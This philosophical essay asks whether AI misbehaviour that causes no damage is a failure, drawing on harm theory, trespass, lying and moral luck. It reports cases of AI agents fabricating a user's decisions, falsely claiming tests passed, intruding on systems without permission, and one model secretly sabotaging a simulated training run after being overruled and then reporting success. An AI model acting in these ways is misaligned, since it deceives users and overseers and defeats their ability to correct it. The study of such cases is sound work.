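# Whether AI misbehaviour that causes no damage should count as a failure

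## What misbehaviour, damage and failure mean here

AI systems sometimes deceive their users, break the rules of a task or attempt sabotage without harming anyone, whether because someone blocked the attempt, because it took place in a simulation, or by luck. People disagree about whether such behaviour is a failure, partly because they disagree about what a failure is. Under one long tradition in ethics and law, an act is wrong to the extent that it does damage, while under another it is wrong if it breaches a right or a rule, whatever the result.

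Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to fix a bug and run the tests. The system fixes the bug, skips the tests and reports that they all passed. A reviewer notices there is no test log, runs the tests herself and finds the code sound. No customer sees a fault and no data is lost.

Cases like this turn up in ordinary use. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce (2026) had a language model grade 8,600 real sessions in which AI systems wrote software. In one session, the system was supposed to interview its user and write the answers into a file that later stages would treat as settled. The question tool was broken and returned only an empty acknowledgement to each of the sixteen questions. The system wrote down specific choices anyway, presented about a dozen of them as the user's decisions, and saved the file to the project. The user then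 asked where the answers had come from, and the file was removed. Transluce's rubric rates a case as severe if either the consequences are serious or the conduct is flagrant. This case was rated severe only because the conduct was flagrant, since the consequences were slight (a document on a side copy of the project). A rubric based only on consequences would have rated it minor.

### Agents, evaluations, sandboxes and misalignment

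*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. A model is a program, usually one that learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the model together with the parts around it, such as a chat window or a filter for dangerous content. Under this distinction, a model can go wrong while the system as a whole still works properly.

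An agent is an AI system that completes a task by taking many steps on its own with software tools, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. An agent has usually acted by the time anyone reads what it did, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Testers often run evaluations in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the system can affect, for instance by cutting off internet access. If the sandbox works, an agent that misbehaves inside it can't damage anything real. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs some of its tests of hacking ability with open internet access, and its *Incident Report* describes agents under test that acted, without permission, on real people and organisations.

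The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI system's tendency to act against human intentions, values or norms. It adds that the intentions may be those of a developer, a user, a community or society at large. This definition does not mention harm, although the same glossary's entries for risk, hazard, safeguard and safety do. The field's standard vocabulary therefore defines some terms by human intentions, values or norms and others by harm. An agent that lies about something trivial, for example, may be misaligned without posing a hazard.

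Misbehaviour is the most everyday and the loosest of these words. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has a workable definition in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which collects 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope) and for deception (what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions). The word "knowingly" excludes honest mistakes. Transluce similarly distinguishes misreading a test log, which is a mistake, from reporting sixteen answers on the basis of an empty reply, which is fabrication. Saying that software "knows" something is awkward, and researchers mostly infer this from the reasoning an agent writes out as it works, which may not reflect what drives its output.

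### Harm, risk, right and wrong

The dominant definitions of harm compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, according to one of their critics, Adam Wingårdh, in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). Under the usual formula, which Hanna gives in *Harm* (2015), an event harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off in the closest possible world without it, meaning the way things would have gone with as little else changed as possible. How much better off the person would have been is a natural measure of how harmful the event was.

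In the case of the skipped tests, the false report does the programmer's customers no harm, because a true one would have left them in the same position. The reviewer did lose some time. Few attempts that somebody catches are completely harmless, since catching them takes work, so "nobody worse off" usually means that the loss is too small to bother with.

The comparison needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline does more than it seems to. The legal philosopher James Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, sets out three, using a doctor who maliciously gives a patient a drug that prolongs a fever:

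- Compared with the moment before, the patient is no worse off. The fever was there already.
- Compared with what would otherwise have happened, it depends. If a second doctor would have poisoned the patient instead, the drug did no harm.
- Compared with what the patient is entitled to, the drug is harmful, because nobody was entitled to interfere with the recovery.

The second answer strikes many people as wrong, and the same problem arises with software. By the plain counterfactual test, an agent does no harm if it deletes a file that a faulty script would have deleted a minute later. Edwards reports a repair by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who asks what position the intervention itself kept the person from reaching. Under her version, the drug harms the patient because it kept the patient from recovering.

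The third baseline avoids the trouble, but it can rule out harmless wrongs by definition. If harm means falling below what one is entitled to, and having one's rights breached is itself a way of being worse off, then every breach of a right is a harm. The question of whether to count harmless wrongs as failures would then never arise. Keeping that question open requires a definition of harm that does not already include rights. The obvious candidate is being worse off than one would otherwise have been, although this definition has awkward cases.

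Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping a database worth a million dollars creates an expected loss of a thousand dollars, even if the database survives. Risk imposition means exposing someone to such a chance, whether or not the harm follows.

A right is a claim that one person holds against others and that puts them under a duty. The owner of a house has a right to decide who comes in, so others have a duty to stay out unless they have permission. A wrong is a breach of such a duty. Harm and wrong often occur together, but either can occur without the other. An agent that carries out its user's foolish investment plan exactly as instructed may harm the user without wronging anyone. In an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, a stranger who naps undetected in someone's bed seems to wrong the owner but harm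 nobody.

On the harm-based view, conduct is wrong, or counts as a failure, because of the damage it does or can be expected to do. A defender of the view can therefore condemn a reckless act that hurt nobody, as long as it was likely to hurt someone. But they cannot count an act as a failure if neither the act nor what it leads to caused damage or could have been expected to.

On the rights-based view, conduct is wrong because it breaches someone's right or authority, whether or not anyone ends up worse off. When the agent invented the user's decisions, it temporarily took away the user's authority to make them. Damage can make a wrong more serious on this view.

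Neither view requires software to be a moral agent with duties of its own. The harm-based view requires only that the software can cause losses, and the rights-based view requires only that something deprived a person of a decision that was theirs to make.

### Four ways to see no damage

"No observable damage" describes what an onlooker has seen, and at least four quite different situations fit it:

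- No damage occurred. An agent says it ran the tests when it had not, and the code turns out to be sound.
- Damage exists but nobody has found it. An agent reports that it closed a security hole, the hole is still open, and an intruder has already copied the customer records.
- A person or a safeguard stopped it. An agent tries to delete a shared database, and a permission check refuses the command.
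- Damage was impossible because the setting was simulated. An agent sabotages a project at a company that exists only in a test script.

Code with an undiscovered leak can look sound for months. Transluce instructs its grading model, in the rubric, to treat "unknown" as "not severe", and says it often could not tell from a transcript how much a skipped test mattered. This is a sensible way to avoid false accusations, but it means that undiscovered damage is counted as no damage. The published rate of severe misleading claims, 1.8% of sessions in the public dataset Transluce used, therefore leaves out any case whose seriousness was unclear from the transcript. METR has the same difficulty with its catalogue, which draws mostly on what companies made public, and says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that the companies never caught or never reported.

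If a safeguard stops an AI system from doing damage, for example by blocking it from deleting a database, the event is a near miss. This differs from an attempt that was never going to do damage. Aviation has collected reports of near misses for decades, but AI law and AI incident databases have not settled whether to count them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that some definitions of an incident require harm to have happened, while others include harm that only might have happened.

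Simulation differs from the other cases because removing a safeguard would still lead to no damage. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models from six companies in invented workplaces and looked for the worst they would do. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a project to remove certain internal representations from another model during training. The agent's message history included its own earlier objections and a ruling from the project lead that the decision was final. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that cancelling the job would alert the team. It then planted a file of zeros where the training program would look for its real instructions, so that the run finished normally but removed nothing, and it reported a success. It admitted the switch only when the project lead, played by another AI model, asked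 pointed questions before release. The project and its lead were invented, so the sabotage could not have harmed anyone even if it had gone undetected. Lynch and colleagues say that these are not real-world incidents but call them early warning signs, which is a claim about what the same model might do elsewhere.

### Three things that can fail

"The AI failed" could mean that the model's dispositions failed, that the safeguards around the model failed, or that the developer failed in its duty of care.

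A disposition is what a model tends to do across many situations, and a single act is only one sample of it. Lynch and colleagues therefore ran the sabotage scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of its 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in one, and the other ten models in none of their 200. Twenty runs per model can show that a behaviour recurs but not which model is worst, especially as the researchers had tuned the scenario on a few of the models. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its runs that the situation might be a test, so some of its sabotage may reflect a disposition to misbehave in what looks like a test. It secretly sabotaged about as often when it voiced that suspicion (7 of 12 runs) as when it didn't (4 of 8), but these numbers are too small to settle much.

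Safeguards are measures meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as permission checks, monitoring programs and human reviewers. They act after something else has gone wrong. When the permission check refuses the agent's command to delete the database, the model's disposition has failed even though the safeguard has succeeded. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, a public list of events involving agents, similarly records separately whether a safeguard worked and whether real harm followed.

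Misbehaviour is sometimes caught without a safeguard, though. In the case of the sixteen unanswered questions, the user noticed because no question had ever appeared, which is closer to luck than to design. The question tool broke first in that session, before the model had invented anything.

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. It concerns what a developer did beforehand, given what it could have known, so a careful developer's model can still cause damage and a careless developer's may cause none for years. METR found that none of the agents in its 44 incidents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could catch every incident "if applied". The companies that build and run the agents decide whether to apply it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states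 that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Where that is true, a developer who left those methods unused may have failed in its duty even if its model never did any damage. A developer who looks for sabotage in a simulation and finds it has uncovered a failure in the model by taking the kind of care the duty requires.

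## The harmless trespass and the harmless lie

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the harm principle, which holds that society may use its power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others". Edwards notes that Mill meant the principle to limit the pressure of public opinion as well as legal punishment.

Strictly speaking, the harm principle is about coercion. Someone could accept it and still think many harmless acts are wrong, as long as they thought nobody may force others to refrain from them. The harm-based view goes further and denies that such acts are wrong unless they were likely to do damage. People often confuse the two, but the standard test case, a stranger's nap, has different implications for each.

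### The nap

Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) describes a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out and sleeps in your bed. Ripstein removes every loss that a defender of the harm principle might point to. The stranger opens the lock with tools that don't damage it. He puts his own sheets over yours, wears lint-free pyjamas and a hairnet, and weighs too little to wear out the mattress. Nobody finds out. Most people still think that he wronged you and that the law may forbid what he did.

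Ripstein's explanation starts from Immanuel Kant's idea of freedom. On a common understanding, you are free to the extent that nobody stops you from achieving your purposes, and the napper stopped you from doing nothing. For Kant, as Ripstein reads him, freedom is the "capacity to choose the ends you will use your means to pursue", a contrast that Wright, in *Kantian Freedom as "Purposiveness"*, sets out. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

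1. Your body and your property are your means, the things you have to act with.
2. You are independent of other people if you decide what your means are for and they don't.
3. The napper used your bed for a purpose you had not chosen.
4. So he took a decision that was yours to make, even though it got in the way of nothing you wanted to do.
5. The state may restrict conduct to keep people independent of one another, so it may forbid the nap.

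Ripstein calls the rule in the last step the sovereignty principle. He takes the word from Mill, who wrote that each individual is sovereign over his own "body and mind" a few sentences after stating the harm principle. Ripstein argues that anyone who takes this sovereignty seriously has to give up the harm principle. No loss appears in any of the five steps. They also explain why permission matters so much, since the same nap would be innocent if you had agreed to it, even though the effect on the mattress would be the same.

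The second step is the most open to doubt. Someone who cares only about how people's lives go will ask why it matters who decides when the decision makes no difference to anyone's life. The legal philosopher John Gardner raises a version of this objection to Ripstein's later book *Private Wrongs*, where Ripstein speaks of an owner's "authority" instead of her sovereignty. Ripstein holds that your word settles what others may do with your things simply because it is your word. In *Ripstein on Private Authority*, Gardner accepts that an owner's word can be final even when it is foolish, but he thinks the arrangement still needs a justification, which its effects might provide. Owners leave good houses empty and exhaust farmland, but letting them decide may still produce less waste and cruelty than the alternatives.

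If Gardner is right, the napper defies an authority that exists partly because of the good it does. A harm theorist could accept this, since the harm-based view would still be true of the system of property, even if the rights-based view were true of the individual trespass.

### Three ways to find a harm

Defenders of the harm principle can widen the meaning of "harm". The American philosopher Joel Feinberg held that an act harms you if it wrongs you by setting back one of your interests, meaning something you have a stake in. On his account, as Edwards reports it, a trespass you never notice can set back an interest without making your prospects in life worse. You have an interest in controlling who uses your home, and the napper set that interest back.

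This is more reasonable than it may sound, since people do seem to have a stake in things they never find out about, such as whether their friends mock them in private. But the interest in control is hard to define without mentioning the owner's right. If the napper had been your landlord's plumber, there by agreement, his unobserved presence would not have set back any interest of yours. Spena (2010), in *Harmless Rapes?*, goes further and defines harm, for the purposes of the harm principle, as the infringement of a right.

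According to Edwards, the criminal law theorist Antony Duff objects that the harm principle becomes vacuous if its defenders adjust "harm" whenever they meet an act they want to ban. Spena has a fair answer, which is that plenty of immoral conduct infringes nobody's rights. A lottery winner who spends everything on racehorses and champagne, and gives nothing to a desperate charity, may be behaving badly, but the charity had no right to the money, so a harm principle based on rights would still protect him from the law.

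In *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, Tahzib quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that "harm" gets its specific meaning from the moral theory that uses it. If that theory is a theory of rights, then the trespasser's nap is harmful because it is wrong, so its harmfulness can't explain why it is wrong.

Another reply keeps the definition of harm unchanged and considers what would happen if the law allowed such acts. Gardner and Shute (2000), in *The Wrongness of Rape*, developed it for a much graver case, in which a man rapes an unconscious woman who never learns of it and whose life goes on exactly as before. They define harm as a change for the worse in someone's prospects, so by their definition he does none. They hold that the law may still forbid the act, because leaving it legal would do harm. More people would commit it, and women would live with more fear. They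 say the same of what they call pure burglaries, which would include the nap.

This may work as a defence of the harm principle, but it fails as a defence of the harm-based view, and Gardner and Shute don't intend it as one. They think the rape is fully wrong even though it harms nobody, and their argument for this applies far beyond their example. A victim who finds out is usually distressed, and she is right to be, because the act was already wrong. If it were wrong only because of her distress, she would have had nothing to be distressed about.

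Spena attacks the legal half of their position. If the act by definition never comes to light, nobody can be punished for it, and a law against it deters nobody. Such acts also do not accumulate into harm the way small amounts of pollution in a river do. A thousand undetected and unfelt violations add up, in his terms, to a thousand zeros. Ripstein makes the same point about naps, which are no more objectionable if many people take them.

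The point about deterrence depends on imagining a law aimed only at the undiscovered cases, and Spena observes that no legislature writes one. A general ban can deter a man standing outside your house with his lock-picking tools, because he doesn't yet know whether he will be caught. Spena's other objection is harder to answer. If an indirect link to harm is enough to justify a ban, too much conduct could be banned. People who sneeze without a tissue spread flu, and life would be worse if everyone constantly interrupted everyone else.

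The last reply is to count fear and insecurity as harm. Nobody is afraid of the original napper, because nobody knows about him. But if the law permitted undetected naps, some people would spend money on locks, and others would feel less able to enjoy their homes. Edwards counts such fear and insecurity as harm where they stop people from doing worthwhile things.

If fear counts as harm, the harm principle no longer limits much. The legal theorist Hamish Stewart illustrates this with an example that Edwards discusses. Suppose that enough people were so traumatised by the thought of others drinking carrot juice that they could no longer get on with their lives. Banning carrot juice would then prevent harm, yet the principle was supposed to stop people from outlawing harmless conduct because they couldn't bear the thought of it.

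Edwards replies that a ban must pass further tests. There must be no morally better way to prevent the harm, and the ban must not do harm out of proportion to what it prevents. One may add a third test, that the banned conduct must be wrong in its own right. Drinking carrot juice isn't wrong, so the third test is enough to answer Stewart's case. Edwards admits that if the harm principle needed this test every time, the principle itself would not rule out any bans, so he relies on the other two tests as well. But the third test is more relevant to what makes an act wrong. Fear of strangers in the bedroom is reasonable because people already have a right to keep strangers out, so the fear can't be what creates that right.

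### Which harm principles the nap refutes

Edwards's main contribution is to show that "the harm principle" is several principles. Some make harm a necessary condition of any ban, and others make it one of several good reasons for a ban. They also differ over whether the ban's effects, the banned act or the lawmaker's aim has to be connected to harm. These two distinctions give six principles, and applying each to the nap gives the following results.

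| What must be connected to harm | Harm is necessary for a ban | Harm is one good reason among others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ban would probably prevent harm | Survives if banning harmless naps prevents harm elsewhere | Untouched |
| The banned act is harmful | Refuted, unless creating a risk also counts | Untouched |
| The lawmaker aims to prevent harm | Survives if that is the lawmaker's aim | Untouched |

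Feinberg's principle belongs in the top right cell, because he also allowed bans on serious offence. Mill's belongs in the bottom left. So the nap example refutes neither of the two most famous versions outright. Under Mill's, though, a legislature may ban the nap to prevent harm but not because it wrongs the owner, which is an odd result.

Edwards defends the principle in the top left. He applies it by comparing a country that bans all trespass with one that bans only harmful trespass. In the second country, some people would enter houses they expected to be empty, and some of them would find the occupant at home. If so, the wider ban prevents harm, so the principle permits that ban. English law treats unwanted touching similarly. Battery covers many touches that hurt nobody, and if harmless touches were legal, more people would misjudge which ones were harmless.

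There is also some hope for the principle in the middle row. The napper arguably creates a small risk without good reason, so a version of the principle that counts unjustified risk might still cover his case. Unjustified risk matters more, though, for drunk drivers than for a careful napper.

Edwards defends only a principle about criminal law. He says explicitly that it does not explain what makes trespass wrong, and that some acts are wrong independently of harm. So the legal principle can be consistent with the nap example, which still counts against the harm-based view of wrongness.

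Edwards describes one way in which harm could make a harmless act wrong. An expert driver who speeds on an empty road endangers nobody. But novices often think they are experts, so a speed limit prevents accidents only if it applies to everyone, and if the limit is justified, the expert does wrong by breaking it. A harm theorist could say the same about the nap. This explanation seems right for speeding, but it has difficulty accounting for the owner's own complaint about the nap, because it gives her no more reason to complain than any other citizen who benefits from the rule. Stewart objects to Gardner and Shute's argument about the law on similar grounds, saying that it "fails to take the individual victim seriously".

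Harm is still relevant. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023), a chapter of *Enforcing Morality*, argues that the harm principle and the sovereignty principle complement each other and that neither has priority.

One argument for the harm principle, which Edwards sketches, starts from the damage that criminal law does. Convictions break up families and end careers, and some of this falls on people who don't deserve it, so only the prevention of harm could justify using criminal law. Recording that an AI system lied to its user does no comparable damage, so a person could accept the harm principle for criminal law and still count harmless misbehaviour as a failure. Mill's version also covers public censure, so it might limit how people treat a company whose product misbehaved, but it is hard to see how it could apply to an entry in a fault log.

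### A lie that costs nothing

Suppose a woman leaving work asks a colleague to go back and check that the office door is locked. He knows the door locks itself. He waits in the stairwell for two minutes and then tells her he checked it. She goes home, the office is safe, and she never finds out. He didn't risk anyone's property, because he knew the door was locked. If he had told her the truth, she might have gone back to check and been ten minutes late for dinner.

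Mill discussed lying in *Utilitarianism*, where he argued that every departure from the truth weakens people's trust in one another's word, on which social life depends. This lie doesn't, at least not directly, since nobody knows about it. Mill also thought that lying wears away the liar's own habit of truthfulness. That may be so, but it is a prediction about the colleague's later conduct and could turn out to be false. If he never told another lie, this account would leave nothing wrong with the first one. (Whether harmless cheating makes an AI system more likely to cheat harmfully is likewise something that researchers have to test.)

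Gardner and Shute's remarks on contracts suggest a better distinction, between why an act is wrong and why society should discourage it. They agree that a breach of contract tends to damage the practice of making reliable agreements, even when the other party loses nothing, and that this damage helps to justify a legal remedy. But they think the breach is wrong because it breaks an obligation that someone voluntarily took on. The lie is similar. The colleague agreed to check the door and then gave his word that he had. Society has good reason to discourage such conduct because it damages trust, but that damage is a poor description of what he did to her.

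Their argument about distress also applies here. If the woman learned the truth a year later, she would probably be annoyed about the lie, not the door. A harm theorist can answer that her annoyance is a useful reflex, because people who get away with small lies often go on to tell bigger ones. That may be true, but suppose someone proved to her that he had been perfectly honest ever since. She would be relieved about his character but still think he shouldn't have lied to her.

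Kant's discussion of the false promise in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) offers an account of what annoys her. Someone who borrows money on a promise he doesn't mean to keep treats the lender in a way the lender can't possibly agree to, because the plan works only if the lender doesn't know about it. The colleague did this on a small scale. He reasonably judged that knowing how the lock worked was as good as checking it, but then he made sure the woman had no chance to disagree. It was up to her to decide what would satisfy her, much as it was up to you to decide about the bed.

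Kant himself saw a difference between lying and trespass. Strangers need the owner's permission to enter a house, but people don't normally need permission to tell someone something. In the legal part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he holds that telling people something untrue doesn't generally violate their rights, because it is up to them whether to believe it. He makes an exception for lies that directly infringe a right, such as a false claim that someone has agreed to a contract. He condemned other lies too, but as breaches of a duty that liars owe to themselves. A theory of Ripstein's kind may therefore count the nap, but not an idle boast at a party, as a violation of rights.

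The colleague's lie falls between them. She had given him a task and was entitled to an honest report on it. An AI agent's false report that it has run the tests is similar, and differs from the boast because the programmer asked for the tests and will use the report to decide what to do next. The agent described earlier, which wrote down answers its user had never given, was closer still to Kant's exception, since it claimed she had made decisions she hadn't made.

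In *Speech Matters* (2014), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin separates lying from deceiving and gives a different account of why lying is wrong. People can't look into each other's minds, so they depend on sincere speech to learn what others think, and a liar misuses the means they have for doing this. On her account, a lie can be wrong even if the hearer sees through it. If the wrong consisted in the hearer's loss of control over her own judgement, a false test report that she disbelieved from the start would be only an attempt, because it would take nothing from her. On Shiffrin's account, the lie is complete as soon as the speaker tells it, whether or not the hearer believes the report.

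### Whether an AI system can wrong anyone

If a cat, rather than a stranger, gets in through the window and sleeps on your bed, it too uses the bed for a purpose you didn't choose and leaves no trace. But nobody thinks the cat has wronged you. Ripstein's principle concerns the independence of persons from one another, and a cat can't owe you respect for yours. In the intrusions Anthropic disclosed, AI agents entered computer systems without permission or notice, and two of the owners were unaware of them. Such an agent could be more like the stranger or more like the cat.

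The comparison with the stranger has some merit. Unlike a cat, an agent can restate an instruction and write out a reason for going against it. When Google's Gemini sabotaged a simulated project, it wrote in its reasoning that the more open method would alert the team. If owing a duty only requires recognising a rule and acting on it, some current systems may qualify. Many philosophers require more, perhaps that whoever owes the duty can care about the reasons behind it, or has something at stake when held to account. It is doubtful that language models meet either condition.

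If a model can nevertheless owe duties, then the agent that invented its user's answers wronged her, and "failure" means a moral failure by the model. The failure was complete when the agent presented the answers as hers, before anyone used the file. We would also have to consider the model's excuses, and it might have a good one if its training rewarded it for appearing to have finished a task.

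A second possibility is that the developer wrongs the user through the model. A man who trains his cat to slip into the neighbours' houses wrongs the neighbours, whether or not the cat is to blame. A company that sells an agent, knowing that it often reports work it hasn't done, is in a partly similar position, though the company doesn't want the false reports and they serve no purpose of its own. It wrongs its customers by selling them a product that it knows will sometimes take over decisions that belong to them. If an agent intrudes on an outsider, whoever sent it there may also be responsible.

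If "failure" means that a developer or operator didn't meet its obligations, two agents could give identical false reports and only one might count as a failure. Suppose one company had tested its agent for fabrication and fixed what it found, while the other had never tested. Perhaps only the second company failed anyone. This definition is sensible for assigning blame, but it is a bad way to count how often models fabricate, because the count would fall whenever developers took more care, even if the models behaved exactly as before.

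How much this option can explain depends partly on what a right is. Gardner contrasts two theories. For the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, your right against someone and that person's duty to you are the same relation, described from different sides. If a model can't owe duties, then on this theory you have no rights against it, and any complaint has to start from a duty that some person or company owed you. For Raz, rights come first and give rise to duties, and Gardner groups Ripstein with Raz. On their view, your right to decide what happens to your own project can exist before anyone has worked out who must do what to protect it, and it can be the reason the people who build and run agents have duties at all.

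The remaining option is to define failure as not doing what one was supposed to do, which doesn't require a wrongdoer. A lift that stops at the wrong floor has failed, even if the passenger was glad to walk, and nobody thinks the lift owed the passenger anything. The International AI Safety Report's definition of misalignment can be read this way, since a system can conflict with people's intentions without owing anyone a duty. But something can fail in this sense only if someone has set a standard for it. A tree that falls across a road also takes a decision away from a driver, but it hasn't failed, because nobody set a standard for it.

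The drawback of counting every breach of a standard as a failure is that standards can cover trivial things. An agent that indents with spaces when a programmer asked for tabs has breached a standard, and so has an agent that reports tests it never ran. Hardly anyone would call these equally serious, but if the code is sound, neither has done any damage, so damage can't explain the difference. The programmer can see the wrong indentation and change it, while the false report takes away her choice about whether to release untested code. So even someone who thinks that software can't wrong anybody may need the idea of a person's rights to rank its failures.

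Ranking them this way requires knowing which decisions the user had kept for herself. People usually hand over authority for a particular job and within limits, as Gardner says of a head cook who puts someone in charge of the appetisers. A user who lets an agent edit a file has probably not asked it to make up her mind for her. Often nobody has spelled out whether she has also let it delete an old copy or skip a slow test, and in those cases it can be unclear whether the agent failed at all.

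## The drunk driver who gets home safely

The napper and the colleague in the stairwell both took care that nobody would suffer. More often, people do something dangerous and are lucky that nobody gets hurt. A man drives home drunk, swerves onto an empty pavement and still gets home safely. Another man, equally drunk, makes the same swerve on a street where a woman is walking, and kills her. Most people think the second man did something much worse, although the only difference is where the woman happened to be.

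The same puzzle arises when someone means to do harm. A would-be killer aims at his enemy and pulls the trigger, but the gun jams. He had the same intent as a murderer and prepared just as carefully, and he didn't know the gun was faulty.

### Moral luck

Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. Bernard Williams introduced the name, and he and Thomas Nagel set out the problem in a pair of papers in 1976. It starts from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) calls the control principle: we may judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on things they control. Two people who differ only in ways that neither controls therefore deserve the same judgement. The two drunk drivers differ only in that way, yet hardly anyone judges them alike.

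In *Moral Luck*, Nagel won't simply drop the control principle, because he finds it convincing each time he applies it to a new case. But he also denies that the harsher verdict on the unlucky driver is a passing emotion. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, before he opens the bathroom door, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't.

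Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence and attempt, people seem to set blame by multiplying the fault by the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, this would assign no blame to the man whose gun jammed, since he caused no harm, and nobody believes that. Adding fits better, with some blame for the fault and more for the result. It is then an open question whether the part added for the result is really blame.

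Part of the difference between the drunk driver who kills someone and the one who gets home safely may be what Williams called agent-regret. His example was a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander doesn't, and he may want to make amends to the family. The drunk driver who killed someone has reason to feel agent-regret and the lucky one has none, which is a real difference between them. But the faultless lorry driver feels it too, so it isn't evidence that the unlucky drunk driver is more to blame than the lucky one.

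The philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of someone's responsibility (what they are responsible for) from its degree (how blameworthy they are). On his view, a drunk driver who kills someone is responsible for a death and one who gets home safely isn't, but they are equally blameworthy. The distinction also applies to software. Suppose two copies of an AI agent send the same forbidden command to delete a database, and a permission check blocks one of the commands. Only the other copy destroys anything, but an engineer deciding whether to trust the model learns the same thing from both.

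Some evidence also suggests that people don't blame others more for bad luck alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which Kneer and Machery gave participants pairs of stories that differed only in how they ended. People who compared both versions tended to blame the characters equally, while people who read only one assigned more blame if it ended badly, almost entirely because they thought the character had been more negligent. They seem to have inferred the carelessness from the damage, an error related to what accident investigators call outcome bias. If this is typical, ordinary reactions to the two drivers are poor evidence that luck changes what anyone deserves.

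Luck also affects which situations people face. Nagel observes that a man who led a quiet life in Argentina might have become a concentration camp officer if he had not left Germany on business in 1930. Zimmerman thinks such a man is as blameworthy as an actual officer if he would freely have done the same things, though many people find this hard to accept. It is usually impossible to find out what a person would have done, but a tester can put an AI model in the situation and watch, which is a main reason for running evaluations.

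### Attempts, endangerment and the penal lottery

Courts punish dangerous conduct that causes no harm, but usually less severely than conduct that does. In England, a drunk driver who gets home safely faces at most six months in prison. If he drives carelessly and kills someone, the maximum sentence is life.

Criminal law punishes conduct that did no damage mainly as an attempt, where someone set out to commit a crime and failed, or as endangerment, where someone exposed others to danger, whether or not he wanted to hurt anyone. Drink-driving is close to endangerment, though the prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone was near the car. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures, contains a general offence of recklessly putting another person in danger of death or serious injury. It also grades attempts as severely as the completed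 crime, except for attempts at the gravest felonies, including murder.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why an offender should get a lighter punishment because the harm he intended happened not to occur, when he may be "equally dangerous and equally wicked". David Lewis takes up the question in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989) with two men, Dee and Dum, who try equally hard to shoot their enemies. Dee hits and Dum misses. Lewis finds no difference in what they deserve, how strongly society should express its abhorrence, or how much protection it needs from them. A heavier penalty for success doesn't deter more people either, because a gunman who has decided to shoot makes no further decision about whether to hit.

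Lewis considers several defences of punishing failed attempts less than successful ones. One is that if a failed attempt already carried the full penalty, a man who had missed would have nothing to lose by shooting again. Lewis answers that a court could punish two attempts more than one. Another defence is that success is some evidence of a wholehearted attempt, with more planning and persistence behind it. Lewis agrees that wholehearted attempts deserve more punishment, but success is unreliable evidence of them. Even if older criminals were on average more wholehearted than younger ones, it would be unjust to lengthen sentences according to age.

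He then offers a defence of his own, which is that the existing practice is a lottery in disguise. In what he calls a penal lottery, the punishment is itself a risk of harm. He gets from an open lottery to the existing practice in six steps, assuming a legal system that executes murderers:

1. A court convicts everyone who tried to kill, whether or not they succeeded, and makes each of them draw a straw. A man who exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and dies if he draws a short one.
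2. An official draws the straws in secret before the trial.
3. The official announces the result straight away, so everyone knows what will happen if the court convicts.
4. Winners get a short prison sentence, so that people still take the trial seriously.
5. Instead of drawing straws, the official re-enacts the crime with a stand-in for the victim. If the stand-in dies, the criminal loses.
6. The original crime takes the place of the re-enactment. If the victim died, the criminal dies, and if the victim lived, he goes to prison for a short time.

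The sixth arrangement is what such a system already does. Lewis claims that no step makes any significant difference to justice, so the existing practice is just if an open lottery would be. People accept lotteries as fair when assigning a burden that can't be divided. Still, he doubts that the practice is just: "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

Even if the defence worked, it would give no reason to regard Dum's attempt as less of a failure than Dee's. On Lewis's account, they are equally guilty and get the same sentence, which is to enter a lottery that Dee loses. A developer who retrained a model only when its misbehaviour did damage would be running a similar lottery with less justification. Retraining is meant to remove the fault, and a model whose misbehaviour happened to do no damage has the same fault.

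### Expected harm

A harm theorist doesn't have to follow sentencing practice. The most defensible version of the harm-based view is to judge conduct by its expected harm, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The actual outcome matters only as evidence of what the probabilities were.

Suppose the earlier agent's 1-in-1,000 chance of wiping a $1 million database comes from running a clean-up command without making a backup. The expected cost is $1,000 each time, whether or not the database is wiped. If a backup costs $20 and would prevent the loss, skipping it is a mistake that costs $980 on average. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test for negligence, under which someone is careless if the precaution they left out would have cost less than the probability of the loss times its size.

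Suppose the agent does this 1,000 times and the risks are independent. The chance that all 1,000 runs are harmless is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The chance of exactly one loss is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. The expected cost of the 1,000 runs is $1 million, but a company could easily complete them and see no losses. The chance of at least one loss reaches 95% after about 3,000 runs.

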